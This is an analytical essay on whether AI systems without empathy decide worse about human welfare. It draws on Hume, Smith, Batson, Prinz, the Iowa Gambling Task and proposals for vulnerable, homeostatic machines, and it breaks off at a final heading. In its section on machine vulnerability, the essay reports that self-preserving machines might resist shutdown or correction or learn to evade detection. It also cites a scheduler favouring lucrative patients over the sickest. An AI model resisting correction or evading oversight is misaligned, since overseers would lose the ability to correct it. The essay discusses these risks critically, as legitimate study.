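# Empathy in Moral Reasoning, and Whether AI Systems Without It Decide Worse About Human Welfare

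## What empathy is and what the question asks

The word "empathy" can mean sharing what another person feels, working out what they feel or think, or caring how they fare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empathy*, the psychologist Edward Titchener brought the word into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung* ("feeling into"), which writers on aesthetics had used to explain how people find objects beautiful. David Hume and Adam Smith had already given the subject a central place in their moral philosophy in the eighteenth century, under the name "sympathy". Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about whether empathy improves or distorts moral decisions.

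The disagreement now also applies to AI systems, which hospitals, public offices and companies use to help decide who gets care, money and advice. A common complaint about these systems is that they have no empathy. The complaint matters most if a decider without empathy makes decisions that are worse for human welfare, meaning how well people's lives go for them. Whether such a decider does so depends on what exactly it lacks.

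### One letter, four responses

Suppose an official in a benefits office opens a letter from a man whose payments the office stopped without notice after he missed an assessment. He was in hospital that day. He now owes two months' rent and cannot sleep, and he apologises three times for troubling her.

She may begin to feel dread as she reads, because he does. This is affective empathy, which means feeling what another person feels because they feel it. It differs from emotional contagion, in which people pick up a mood without noticing where it came from. An official who turns gloomy because her colleagues are gloomy, without noticing the cause, has not empathised with them. The social psychologist Daniel Batson (2011) points out in *These Things Called Empathy* that researchers who define empathy this way often accept a merely similar emotion, but never make clear how similar it has to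 be.

She may also work out that he is frightened and, from his apologies, that he is ashamed, while feeling little herself. This is cognitive empathy. Batson distinguishes two ways of doing it: imagining how the other person feels, based on what one knows about him, and imagining how one would feel in his place. The official has savings and a sister with a spare room. If she imagines how *she* would feel about two months of arrears, she may conclude that he is exaggerating, or start thinking about her own job instead of him. Anyone who knows how the threat of eviction affects people can also infer his fear from the facts in the file, without imagining either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as cognitive empathy too, though the name fits loosely, because people tend to associate empathy with knowing a state from the inside.

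Empathic concern, also called "compassion" or "sympathy", is caring about the man's welfare for his own sake. It does not require the official to share his feeling. Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, gives the example of an unconscious accident victim, for whom people feel concern even though he has no conscious distress to share. If the man were too ill to know that his money had stopped, and his daughter had written the letter instead, the official could be just as sorry for him.

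In the same essay, Batson describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked undergraduate women to read about a volunteer helping "Kayla" recover from a badly broken leg. Kayla was a fellow student, a small child, a dog or a puppy, depending on the version. The readers rated the student as most like themselves but reported the least concern for her. On a scale from 1 to 7, their concern was 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. These results make it hard to believe that concern is only a matter of feeling for oneself in somebody else, although self-reports after a short article are modest evidence and cannot rule out that the readers also shared some imagined pain.

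Personal distress is the official's own upset at the man's suffering, and it makes her want relief for herself. Batson thinks such distress can move people to help, but may not when there is an easier way to feel better. The official could simply put the letter at the bottom of the pile. Distress is also a poor sign of sympathy for the sufferer. Batson cites a study in which parents at high risk of abusing a child more often reported distress at the sight of a crying infant, while those at low risk reported more sympathy.

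In practice the official may go through all four responses before she turns the page, so they are hard to measure separately. Early researchers tended not to try.

### What Batson and Prinz mean by "empathy"

Much of the dispute over empathy's value depends on which of these responses a writer means. Some definitions cover several of them. For example, Zaki (2016), in *Empathy*, includes both sharing other people's states and understanding them. Two other authors, on opposite sides of the dispute, use narrower definitions that barely overlap.

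Batson defines empathy as "an other-oriented emotional response congruent with the perceived welfare of another person". "Congruent" means only that the response is negative when things go badly for the other person and positive when they go well. An official who feels sorry for a frightened man meets the definition without being frightened. The philosopher Jesse Prinz quotes this wording in *Is empathy necessary for morality* (2011) but declines to use it, suggesting that "concern" would be a better name for what Batson describes. In a companion paper, *Against Empathy* (2011), he takes empathy to be "feeling an emotion that we take another person to have". Prinz observes that people can be concerned for a plant or a crumbling building, which have no feelings to share.

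Batson's report that empathy produces altruism need not contradict Prinz's argument that empathy is bad for morality, because Batson means concern and Prinz means shared feeling. Even if Prinz is right that shared feeling is a biased guide, and the official's dread pulls her towards whoever writes the most vivid letter, we can't yet conclude anything about her concern for claimants in general. Prinz accepts this. In the first of his papers he leaves open that concern may be highly important to morality, though in the second he finds it of limited use. Batson's experiments, in turn, support concern as a source of altruistic motives, so they don't undermine Prinz's case against shared feeling. Batson says he knows of no evidence that the other things called empathy have this effect, except where they promote concern. Prinz also complains that some studies presented as evidence for the value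 of empathy may really be evidence for the value of concern.

Shared feeling and concern are harder to separate than they seem, however. The definition that Prinz quotes comes from the opening page of *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995), whose two experiments supported the proposal that empathy in Batson's sense can lead people to allocate help unjustly. Prinz calls this kind of empathy concern, so in his terms the experiments are evidence against concern. In *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2017) argue more generally that people feel both more empathy and more concern for those who are near, familiar and few, probably because empathy increases concern. If they are right about the cause, an argument against shared feeling also applies indirectly to concern.

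Persson and Savulescu also offer their own definition, by which empathising with someone who has hit his thumb with a hammer means vividly imagining his pain without being in pain. People can do this deliberately. The official could decide to imagine the nights of a claimant whose letter is two flat lines long, and her reason would then partly control her empathy. The objection that empathic feelings arise involuntarily has less force against empathy of this kind.

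### Judging, being moved, and choosing

A moral judgement is a verdict that an act is right, wrong, better or worse. The official makes one if she concludes that the office wronged the man by stopping his money. Moral motivation is what moves her to act on that verdict. Her choice is what she then does, such as restoring the payments, passing the file to a supervisor, or doing nothing. People often make a moral judgement without being moved to act on it. They also sometimes choose well without making one, as the official would if she restored the payments only because her screen showed an error.

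Claims for empathy differ in strength as well as in which of these they concern. In *Empathy and Moral Judgment*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen (2016) distinguishes two claims. The stronger is that affective empathy is among the causes of every moral judgement about situations that stir other people's feelings, and the weaker is that it helps to explain why people hold certain moral norms. Few people defend the stronger claim. The official can see that the office gave no notice and classify that as unfair without feeling anything. Her case is still compatible with the weaker claim, because the norm about notice may have caught on when people felt for claimants who lost their income overnight, and she may have learned it from others without sharing their feeling. Kauppinen does not treat this history as proven, since an innate moral sense or parental training might explain the same norms.

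The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Batson himself distinguishes altruistic motivation, which aims at a particular person's well-being, from moral motivation, which is guided by principles of justice and fairness. If the official cares above all about this man's well-being, she may move his file ahead of those of forty others who have waited longer and owe more. Her motive would be unselfish, but her decision would be unfair to the other forty.

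### Three systems without empathy

People who say that AI has no empathy could be describing very different machines. Suppose the benefits office gives the man's case to each of three such machines.

One is a scoring program that adds points for income, dependants and rent arrears, subtracts points for the missed assessment, and outputs the total. Nothing in it represents what anybody feels, so it lacks affective empathy, cognitive empathy, concern and distress. Its designers may have cared about claimants when they set the points, but the program does not take the man's shame into account.

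Another is a language model, an AI system that developers train on a very large body of human writing to predict text, and then train further to act as an assistant. In this later stage, called post-training, developers typically show the model examples of good replies and reward answers that people or other models rate highly. This shapes the model's tone, its refusals and the considerations it tends to raise. Many models also produce step-by-step reasoning, which means they write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps help with hard problems, but they are not guaranteed to show how the model arrived at its answer. Researchers can look for further evidence by steering, which means strengthening or weakening an internal pattern, such as one associated with talk of fear, to see how the model's behaviour changes.

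A good language model given the man's letter will describe his fear and shame, perhaps better than the official would, and draft a kind reply. If cognitive empathy is the ability to infer what someone feels, by whatever means, the model appears to have a good deal of it. But the primatologist Frans de Waal, in an exchange with Batson, argued that nobody would call a response empathy if it had no emotional component. His example was the fraudster Bernie Madoff, who understood what people wanted and used it to exploit them. A language model's ability to describe feelings well does not establish whether it has something that functions as an emotion, felt or not.

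The remaining system is an imaginary machine with concern but no shared feeling. It aims at the man's welfare for his sake, and would do so even if nobody were watching or rating it, but nothing in it resembles his dread. Whether it has "concern" again depends on the definition. Batson's empathic concern is an emotion, so a machine that felt nothing could have at most the altruistic goal that the emotion produces in people. Persson and Savulescu define concern as a desire that things go well for others for their own sake, so the machine would qualify if machines can have desires. They also warn that without empathy people might stop caring about anyone's well-being. They explain this by human evolution and the way an imagined pain can move a person much as a real one does. That explanation gives no direct reason to expect the same of a machine whose goals come from its training, but it also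 doesn't show that training can produce altruistic goals.

### Four questions in place of one

The question of whether AI systems without empathy decide worse about human welfare contains several smaller questions. Batson argues that researchers use the word "empathy" to answer two different questions: how people know what others think and feel, and what leads them to respond with care. Decisions about welfare raise both of these questions and two more.

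1. Does empathy supply knowledge of welfare? The file records arrears of two months. It may take some grasp of fear, perhaps some experience of it, to know how bad those months are for the man.
2. Does empathy weigh people's welfare correctly? The official has one budget and forty-one claimants, most of whom write duller letters.
3. Does empathy supply the motive to help? An official who knows exactly how the man feels may still do nothing. In a machine the corresponding question is what, if anything, in its design or training makes a person's suffering count as a reason to act.
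4. Does empathy give a decision moral worth beyond its outcome? Suppose the scoring program restores the same payments on the same day as a compassionate official would have done. Someone may still think that the man should have had an answer from a being that cared about him.

The answers can differ for knowledge, weighing, motive and moral worth. Empathy might be an excellent source of knowledge but a poor way to weigh competing claims, in which case a decider would want it when reading the letter but not when dividing the budget. A language model might match the official on knowledge, but that would not settle the question of motive. Whether a machine decides "worse" also depends on the comparison. It could do worse than an official who has time for every letter but better than the same official at the end of a long week, and an office with a backlog faces the second comparison. Experiments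 and records of past decisions can help answer the questions about knowledge, weighing and motive. They cannot settle the question of moral worth, which is whether anything is missing even when the outcome is the same.

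## The case that good moral decisions depend on empathy

Most modern arguments that good moral decisions depend on empathy go back to David Hume and Adam Smith. Both thought that people's moral judgements come from sympathy, but Hume thought we sympathise by responding to signs of another person's feeling, while Smith thought we do it by imagining ourselves in that person's situation.

### Hume's sympathy and its correction

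Hume set out his account in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Pitson points out in *Sympathy and Other Selves* that "sympathy" there mostly refers to a mechanism that carries feelings from one person to another, not to a feeling such as pity.

Hume thought that nobody perceives another person's feeling directly. The official in the benefits office has only signs of the man's fear, such as his apologies and his remark that he cannot sleep. From these she forms an idea of his fear, but she is not yet afraid herself. Hume also held that an idea differs from a felt experience, which he called an "impression", only in being fainter. If her idea becomes lively enough, it turns into "the very passion itself", and she feels fear too. The extra liveliness comes from her sense of herself, which is always vivid and makes whatever she connects with herself more vivid. She connects herself to some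 degree with every human being, and more closely with people who are near her, related to her or like her.

For Hume, approval and blame come after sympathy. Suppose a benefits official learns that a colleague stops payments without reading the files. She thinks of the people he leaves short of rent, shares some of their misery, and feels uneasy about the carelessness that caused it. Hume holds that this unease is her disapproval. If the colleague instead read every file twice, she would share the claimants' relief and approve of him. So she usually shares the feelings of people other than the one she is judging.

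Cunningham (2004), in *The Strength of Hume's "Weak" Sympathy*, notes that on this definition the sympathiser receives only the passing feeling that the other person has at the time. Sympathy is therefore an incomplete guide to welfare, since a claimant who has grown used to going hungry may write a calm letter.

Hume knew that sympathy is also uneven. People feel more for acquaintances than for strangers and more for their compatriots than for foreigners, yet they approve equally of "the same moral qualities in China as in England". He explained that people correct for this unevenness. They would constantly contradict each other if everyone judged from their own position, so they "fix on some steady and general points of view". Someone who does this sets aside her own interests and her distance from the case, and considers how a person's character affects those who normally deal with him.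 Hume compared this to judging a handsome face, which gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, though nobody concludes that it has become less handsome.

Taking a general point of view corrects people's judgements better than their feelings. Hume admitted that people seldom heartily love "what lies at a distance from them", whatever they say about its merits. The official might sincerely judge that all forty-one claimants deserve the same attention and still work faster for the one whose letter upset her. The general point of view may therefore correct how she weighs people's welfare without correcting her motives.

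Hume's account is also hard to use as proof that every good decision needs empathy. Once people have general rules about which traits do harm, they can apply them without feeling sympathy each time. Hume called sympathy "the chief source of moral distinctions", which is a claim about where moral norms come from, like the weaker of Kauppinen's two claims. He also accepted that some qualities please people immediately, without sympathy.

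### Smith's change of places

Hume's friend Adam Smith gave imagination the main role in sympathy. When our brother is on the rack, he wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), "our senses will never inform us of what he suffers". We have to imagine ourselves in his situation. Sympathy therefore comes less from seeing someone's passion than from considering "the situation which excites it". In Smith's example, a furious man's anger tends to set us against him rather than against his enemies if we don't know what provoked him. People can also sympathise where there is no feeling to share, as when they pity the dead, or a man who has lost his reason and is laughing and singing.

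Smith thought we approve of someone's feeling when we imagine being in their situation and find that we would feel the same. The official imagines being two months behind with the rent, finds that she would be frightened too, and so approves of the man's fear as suited to its cause. If he had threatened her staff because a payment came one day late, she could not share his anger and would disapprove of it. Since she has savings, she might imagine his situation wrongly. Smith addressed this problem late in the book, writing that someone who condoles with a bereaved father should consider what he would suffer if he were that father, with that father's character, and not what he would suffer as himself.

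Smith thought people correct for partiality by trying to examine their conduct "as we imagine any other fair and impartial spectator would examine it". This spectator knows the facts and has no stake in them, but still sympathises with everyone involved. Smith did not think fellow feeling alone could correct for partiality. He supposed that a humane European would express sorrow at an earthquake that swallowed up China and then sleep soundly, but would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Even so, the man would not sacrifice all those lives to save his finger. Smith concluded that "reason, principle, conscience" restrain him, because benevolence is too feeble to do so. This is a large concession from an author whom later defenders of empathy claim as an ally. On Smith's account, people learn through fellow feeling what it is like to be in somebody else's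 position, but they need reason, principle and conscience to judge how much each position counts.

### Modern versions: always, usually or sometimes

The philosopher Michael Slote makes the strongest modern claim. In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), he proposes that an act is wrong when it expresses a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. In *Moral Sentimentalism* (2010), he adds that approval and disapproval are themselves empathic feelings. On this account, someone who empathises with the official as she treats claimants warmly feels warmed too, and that warmth is approval. The chill they feel at a cold official is disapproval. Slote's observer shares the attitude of the person who acts, whereas Hume's shares the feelings of the people the act affects. Slote also corrects for partiality less than Hume did. He thinks people have a stronger duty to rescue a child drowning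 in front of them than to save a distant one with a donation, because a person with fully developed empathy responds more strongly to the child in front of them.

Slote claims that empathy is necessary in every case because he thinks approval consists of empathy. On this view, a machine that felt nothing could sort acts into right and wrong but could not approve or disapprove of them. This would be a limitation, but it doesn't follow that the machine would sort acts badly. To show that outcomes would be worse, Slote would also need to argue that people or machines without empathy fail to recognize which acts are uncaring.

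In *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000), the psychologist Martin Hoffman argues that moral development usually grows out of empathy. He describes newborns who cry when they hear other babies cry, and toddlers who try to comfort a playmate with things they themselves find comforting. Older children realise that other people have feelings of their own, and later they can feel for somebody's life as a whole or for a group in hardship. Parents build on this when they point out to a child whom he has hurt and how. After many such episodes the child feels guilty at the thought of hurting someone, and that guilt gives some force to the moral rules he later learns. Hoffman recognised that empathy favours people who are familiar or present, and he thought that moral principles could steady it. The theory doesn't require an adult to empathise every time she makes a decision, or rule out other ways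 of becoming moral.

Prinz denies that empathy is *necessary* for this development, partly because an experiment by Nancy Eisenberg-Berg (1979) found strongly empathic reasoning mostly in older pupils. Borg (2014), in *From ape empathy to human morality?*, replies that the experiment may have hidden what younger children can do. Eisenberg-Berg gave 125 schoolchildren stories in which one person's interests conflicted with another's needs. In one, a poor village with just enough food had to decide whether to feed neighbours who had lost their crops in a flood. A young child first had to imagine being the village and then feel for people with no names or faces. Even so, many seven- and eight-year-olds gave reasons such as "because he's hungry", which Eisenberg-Berg counted as an early form of empathic reasoning. Borg adds that one-year-olds already comfort each other. Passos-Ferreira, in *In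 defense of empathy*, also disputes Prinz's view of moral development.

Borg argues that empathy may be necessary for the part of morality that concerns helping people, as opposed to obeying prohibitions, and that it is too early to rule this out. The evidence doesn't settle the question. A child who says "because he's hungry" may be sharing the hungry person's feeling, but he may just as well be concerned about that person, or have heard his parents give that reason. Even if the claim is true of children, it doesn't tell us much about language models, which don't go through childhood but learn from the writing of people who did.

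Masto (2015), in *Empathy and Its Role in Morality*, argues more modestly that empathy is sometimes necessary for identifying the right action, for being moved to perform it, and for deserving the most praise for it. These claims correspond to three of the questions about the benefits office. The official may not realise that a phone call would be kinder than a formal letter unless she senses how much the man dreads another one. She may realise this and still not call him. Or she may call because the office manual tells her to, and deserve less credit than if she had felt for him.

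Because Masto claims only that empathy is sometimes needed, her claims are much harder to refute than Slote's. One official who decides well without empathy is a counterexample to a claim about every case, but not to hers. However, her claims don't establish that any particular machine decides badly. To use them against a system that decides on benefits, a critic would have to show that the cases it handles are among those in which empathy is needed, and that no other source of information or motivation would serve. Such cases might be few if most of the office's work is checking dates and rent levels, but there could be many if the work includes deciding whom to phone.

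### The argument that machines need to be vulnerable

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, apply this tradition to machines. The group includes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, known for his work on the role of feelings in thought. Their complaint is that research on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising and performing emotion and has neglected affect, the felt good-or-bad quality of an experience. They warn that this encourages sociopathic behaviour. ("Sociopathy" is a looser name for roughly what psychologists call psychopathy, a personality pattern that includes callousness, shallow emotion and antisocial conduct.) Set out in steps, the argument is:

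1. AI systems increasingly make decisions that could do people serious and irreversible harm, and designers cannot foresee every such decision and write a rule for it.
2. Where no rule applies, people refrain from harming others largely because other people's suffering affects them.
3. Sociopaths can work out what others feel and respond in a suitable way, but others' suffering affects them little, and their understanding does not reliably stop them from doing harm.
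4. Artificial empathy of the usual kind also consists of working out what people feel and responding in a suitable way, without affect.
5. So there is no good reason to expect it to stop a machine from doing harm.
6. A machine can share someone's affect only if things can go well or badly for the machine itself, which means that it has to be vulnerable.
7. Developers should therefore make machines vulnerable, and link their condition to that of the people around them.

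Damasio and Jonas Kaplan restated the case in January 2026 in an article from their university, the University of Southern California. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, gives the example of a program that schedules operations and begins to favour patients whose insurance pays more over those who are most ill. Kaplan says a list of prohibitions would not be enough, because a model flexible enough to do useful things that nobody anticipated can also do harmful ones. Damasio says that an empathic AI must plan and behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

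The argument relies mostly on comparing machines with sociopaths, and the comparison is weaker than it looks. A callous swindler does harm because he wants money or status and other people's losses don't hold him back. Without those desires, his callousness might do no damage. The scoring program in the benefits office has no feelings, but it also has no desire for anyone's savings. Crable argues instead that machines may be worse than human sociopaths because they don't even fear consequences for themselves. That would be alarming in a machine with harmful goals, but a lack of feeling doesn't establish that a machine has such goals, which depend on its training and instructions.

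One of the article's examples supports this reading. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student who works with Kaplan, describes a model that began making racist remarks and talking about killing people after researchers gave it a few wrong answers to trivia questions, such as that Paris is the capital of Germany. If language models feel nothing, as the article maintains, this one also felt nothing before it was given the wrong answers, so something other than a lack of empathy must explain why its behavior got worse. Feeling what others feel might still have prevented the change, but the example doesn't test that.

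### How a vulnerable machine would come to care

Damasio and Kingson Man published the basic design in 2019. It rests on homeostasis, the process that keeps a living thing's internal conditions, such as temperature and blood chemistry, within the limits it can survive. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, the machine would monitor comparable conditions inside itself and act to keep them in range. It would have a soft body full of sensors to protect, since a cut in its "skin" could threaten the parts beneath. It would learn to connect outside events with changes in its own condition, and signals that its condition was improving or worsening would play the role of feelings.

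Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to explain how concern for others could grow from this. They start with an agent that can suffer damage and can permanently stop working. To survive for long in a world it cannot fully predict, it should keep its options open. They measure options by "empowerment", a quantity from information theory. In its usual form, empowerment is the highest value that the agent can give to

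H(S′) − H(S′|A)

by varying its actions A. H(S′) is the uncertainty about the future state S′ before anyone knows what the agent will do, and H(S′|A) is the uncertainty that remains once they do know. The difference is large when the agent can bring about many different outcomes reliably. It is zero for an agent that has permanently stopped working, because every action then leads to the same state.

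Other agents can widen or narrow what an agent is able to do, and agents that pool resources and information can often achieve more together than alone. An agent that looks far enough ahead therefore has a reason to keep its partners in good condition. The paper also suggests that the boundary of the self is negotiable. An agent that treats whatever it can reliably predict and coordinate with as part of itself may come to protect a dependable partner much as it protects its own arm.

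This explains cooperation better than it explains care. The authors mention eldercare as one use for such machines, but a bedridden 90-year-old woman can do little to widen a robot's future options, and she may be neither predictable nor easy to coordinate with. A robot that looked after people because they were useful to it would have the least reason to look after those who most need it. The authors describe other agents' welfare as "instrumentally and potentially constitutively relevant" to the agent's own survival. Whether the robot could have anything like empathic concern depends on the word "constitutively", because empathic concern is concern for the woman's own sake, and the robot would lack it if her welfare mattered only as a means.

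The experiments so far are small simulations. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe one in which an agent shares an environment with a "pet". The designers gave the agent no goal of helping, only a drive to keep as many paths through the environment open as possible. When they extended this drive to include the pet's states, the agent gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move around more. Other simulations, such as those in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), use agents that must maintain their energy to survive. According to Christov-Moore and colleagues, these agents helped a partner only when the designers made the partner's deviations from a healthy state count in the agent's own drive, not when the agent could merely observe the partner's condition.

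The result supports the claim that working out what another feels isn't enough to produce help. But both groups of agents were vulnerable, and only the group that the designers had linked to their partners helped. The simulations cannot rule out that designers could instead write the partner's welfare into the goals of an agent with no needs of its own. The helping agents' motive isn't clearly concern, either. An agent that helps to restore its own balance resembles Batson's distressed bystander, who may look for an easier way to feel better. If the agent could cut the link, or move out of range of its partner's signals, it would have no further reason to help.

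### Proposals for care without vulnerability

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued that developers should try to build something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it cares about people even when it is more powerful than they are. According to CNN, he told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that people will not be able to keep systems much smarter than themselves submissive. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He expected that an AI with such an instinct would not want to remove it, because it would not want people to die, but he said he did not know how to build one.

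Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, answered on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of what LeCun had been saying for several years. LeCun wants engineers to hardwire AI systems to act only to complete objectives that people give them, within fixed guardrails. Empathy and submission to humans would be the most important guardrails, alongside many simple ones such as not running people over. LeCun compared these built-in guardrails to the drives that evolution gave animals, including the drive to look after their young.

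Neither proposal requires the machine to be vulnerable or to feel anything, so both resemble the imaginary machine that aims at the claimant's welfare without sharing his dread. They differ on who should be in charge. A mother overrules her baby many times a day for its own good, and a system that did the same to adults would break LeCun's rule of submission. Maternal care is also an odd model for an office with forty-one claimants, since mothers strongly favor their own children. Hinton would need an instinct that extended to everyone equally, and the evolved maternal instinct does not. LeCun's proposal leaves open what "empathy" would mean as an engineering requirement and how anyone would check that a system met it. The two proposals show that people have thought of alternatives to vulnerability, but not that those alternatives would work.

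### The risks of a machine with something to lose

Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that a machine built to preserve itself "might resist shutdown or correction". But they argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share our priorities. They also expect an agent to be wary of drastic actions once it has learned how hard some losses are to undo.

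However, beings that share a predicament may not share priorities. All humans are mortal, yet they have fought over food and land throughout history. An agent's caution about irreversible losses would also cover its own shutdown, the most irreversible loss it can suffer. Crable notes that threatening today's AI systems with shutdown could teach them to evade detection, and a machine designed to avoid its own end would have that incentive from the start.

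Man and Damasio anticipated this worry in 2019. As Science News reports, they thought a feeling robot would not be dangerous if it also had access to the feelings of others, and they proposed two rules for robots, that they should feel good and feel empathy. But the robot's safety would then depend on its empathy working. If engineers got the self-preservation right and the empathy slightly wrong, the robot would be better at protecting itself but not at protecting anyone else. Hinton's view partly defends the proposal. He expects any capable system to adopt survival as a subgoal, because it cannot achieve its other goals if it is switched off. If he is right, robots built without vulnerability would also try to preserve themselves, though that is a poor reason to strengthen that drive.

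The remaining objection is that the machine itself might suffer. *Artificial consciousness*, a review of research on conscious machines, reports a proposal to suspend such research until 2050 for this reason. It also describes attempts to imagine a system that is conscious but does not suffer, modelled on the meditative states of Buddhist tradition. Such a system would probably not help Damasio and his colleagues, who want the machine to register harm to other people as harm to itself.

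The seriousness of the objection depends on what counts as vulnerability. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) treats distress as a threat to homeostasis and observes that many robots already deal with it, as a Roomba does when it returns to its charging station. Few people worry that a Roomba suffers, and few would think that running low on charge qualifies it to decide a benefits claim. If the proposed machines have only a more elaborate version of the same thing, they pose little moral problem, but it is unclear why their empathy would differ in kind from the performance it was meant to replace. If they do feel other people's distress, an office that gave one of them all forty-one letters would make it suffer forty-one times every working day.

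## The case that feelings carry information about welfare

Feelings may be evidence about welfare. A benefits official reading a claimant's letter may feel dread before she has added up his arrears, and the strength of her dread may reflect how badly he is doing. If so, a decision-maker that feels nothing lacks a source of evidence about welfare, even if it has the best of motives. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore think people consult their feelings much as they consult other information. Damasio thinks bodily reactions mark options as good or bad, and the philosopher Peter Railton thinks feelings are estimates of value that people learn and can correct.

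### Asking "How do I feel about this?"

Schwarz and Clore (2003) hold in *Mood as Information* that people often judge something by asking themselves, usually without noticing, "How do I feel about this?" Psychologists call this theory affect-as-information. A feeling is good evidence about a thing if that thing caused it. But people can't always tell what caused a feeling, and by default they treat it as a response to whatever they are thinking about. An official who had a miserable journey to work might therefore think a claimant's situation is worse than it is.

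Schwarz and Clore reported their two original experiments in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). In one, 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail, and then rated their satisfaction with life. Some had heard that the room made people tense and depressed, some that it made people elated, and some had heard nothing about it. Among students who described sad events, those who had heard the room was depressing could blame it for their mood, and they rated their lives higher than those who had heard nothing. Those who expected the room to cheer them up rated their lives lower. Beliefs about the room made no such difference among students who described happy events.

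The design tested a rival explanation, that sad people rate their lives badly because sadness brings other sad things to mind. All the sad students had just recalled a sad event. If sad memories had caused their low ratings, the story about the room should have mattered little.

In the other experiment, interviewers who pretended to be calling from out of town telephoned 84 students, either on the first sunny days of spring or during a later spell of rain. Students called on sunny days reported more satisfaction with their lives than those called on rainy days, but not if the interviewer had first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" The question apparently reminded students on rainy days that the weather might explain their mood, so they didn't treat a bad mood as a sign that their lives were going badly.

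Later researchers have mostly failed to find the weather effect. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) describes an analysis of 90,000 observations from an Australian household survey in which the effect was practically zero. Lucas and a co-author (2013) examined more than a million Americans and found that weather did not reliably affect life satisfaction. A review, *How weather conditions affect well-being*, cites a German study that did find a link, so the true effect may not be zero everywhere. But an effect as large as the one in 1983 is hard to believe. It was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, whereas people who have married in the past year differ from people who have lost a spouse by about 1.5.

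This is weaker evidence against the theory than against the experiment. Schwarz told Simonsohn that the study was about people mistaking the source of their moods, and that the large surveys had not measured mood. Simonsohn agrees that the theory may still be right. If weather barely changes people's moods, the surveys provide little evidence about how people use their moods.

A more recent test gives the theory some support. In *Life satisfaction and happiness in patients shielding from the COVID-19 global pandemic* (2020), O'Donnell, Wilson and colleagues telephoned 200 kidney transplant patients who were isolating at home. The 114 patients who were first asked how the pandemic was making them feel rated their life satisfaction 1.01 points higher out of ten than the others did. The theory predicts this if the question helped patients to blame the pandemic for their low mood. But the same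 patients also rated their current happiness 0.64 points higher. The theory is about the conclusions people draw from a mood, so it doesn't explain why the mood itself would improve. Some patients may have been happier because someone had asked how they felt.

Schwarz and Clore distinguish moods from emotions such as anger. Anger is about something in particular, unlike a bad mood, so people are less likely to mistake its cause. The official's dread at the letter has an obvious source, so it should mislead her less than a general gloom would. But knowing the source doesn't tell her whether the dread is proportionate.

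### Somatic markers and the Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's somatic markers are bodily states, or the brain's representations of them, that correspond to a person's emotional reactions to possible actions. For example, a tightening stomach might mark one option as bad before the person has thought it through. Damasio thinks these markers can guide choices whether or not people notice them.

Much of the evidence comes from a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, describe it in detail:

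1. The player sees four decks of cards and tries to finish with as much play money as possible. Nobody tells her how the decks differ or that the game ends after 100 cards.
2. Every card from two of the decks pays $100, and every card from the other two pays $50.
3. Some cards also cost her money. In the long run she loses an average of $25 a card on the $100 decks and gains an average of $25 a card on the $50 decks. Within each pair, one deck has rarer but larger losses.
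4. The experimenters measure how well her skin conducts electricity, which rises when she sweats slightly, as people do when they are aroused or anxious.
5. After 20 cards, and then after every 10, they stop the game and ask her to tell them all she knows about it and how she feels about it.

In 1997 Damasio, Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported that healthy players began to choose the better decks before they could say which decks were better. The players also sweated more when about to choose from a bad deck, apparently before they knew it was bad. This suggested that their bodies had responded to the danger before they were aware of it. According to a review by Dunn, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, lacked these warning responses and played worse. Damage there also affects some moral judgements.

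Maia and McClelland suspected that the players had known more than they said. Players asked an open question such as "tell me all you know" may leave out a hunch that seems too tentative to mention. Maia and McClelland therefore gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a much more detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck, named the one they would choose if they could use only one from then on, and estimated how much each deck paid, how often it cost them money and how much it cost them when it did. The experimenters used these estimates to calculate each student's expected return from each deck. For example, if a student thought that a deck paid $100 a card but cost $250 on half of its cards, the expected return was 100 − (0.5 × 250) = −$25 a card.

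Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice, counting a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had done best for that player so far. The order of the cards is fixed, and the $100 decks are ahead early in the game, so a player who prefers them then is responding sensibly to what she has seen.

At every interruption, most students in the second group could identify a good deck. They identified good decks more reliably than they chose them, perhaps because some were still exploring. Almost everyone who chose well could also give figures that would justify the choice. One apparent exception had a reason in words, and another seemed to have been choosing at random. When Maia and McClelland asked the original questions, they got the original pattern of results, which suggests that the older method had missed much of what players knew.

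Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that the repeat study had included no patients and no skin-conductance readings. They also argued that the theory concerns the processes, conscious or not, that come between what people know and what they do. On this reading, the students who knew which deck was better and still chose a worse one do not count against the theory.

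The reply is fair, but if somatic markers help turn knowledge into action, they have more to do with motive than with knowledge, and a machine might get from knowledge to action in some other way. Maia and McClelland's results don't rule out that feelings helped the students learn about the decks, but they remove the best reason for thinking that those feelings carried information beyond what the students knew. The game also concerns the player's *own* losses. A somatic marker could give the official information about the claimant's losses only if his situation produced a reaction in her that matched them.

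### Railton's learned estimates

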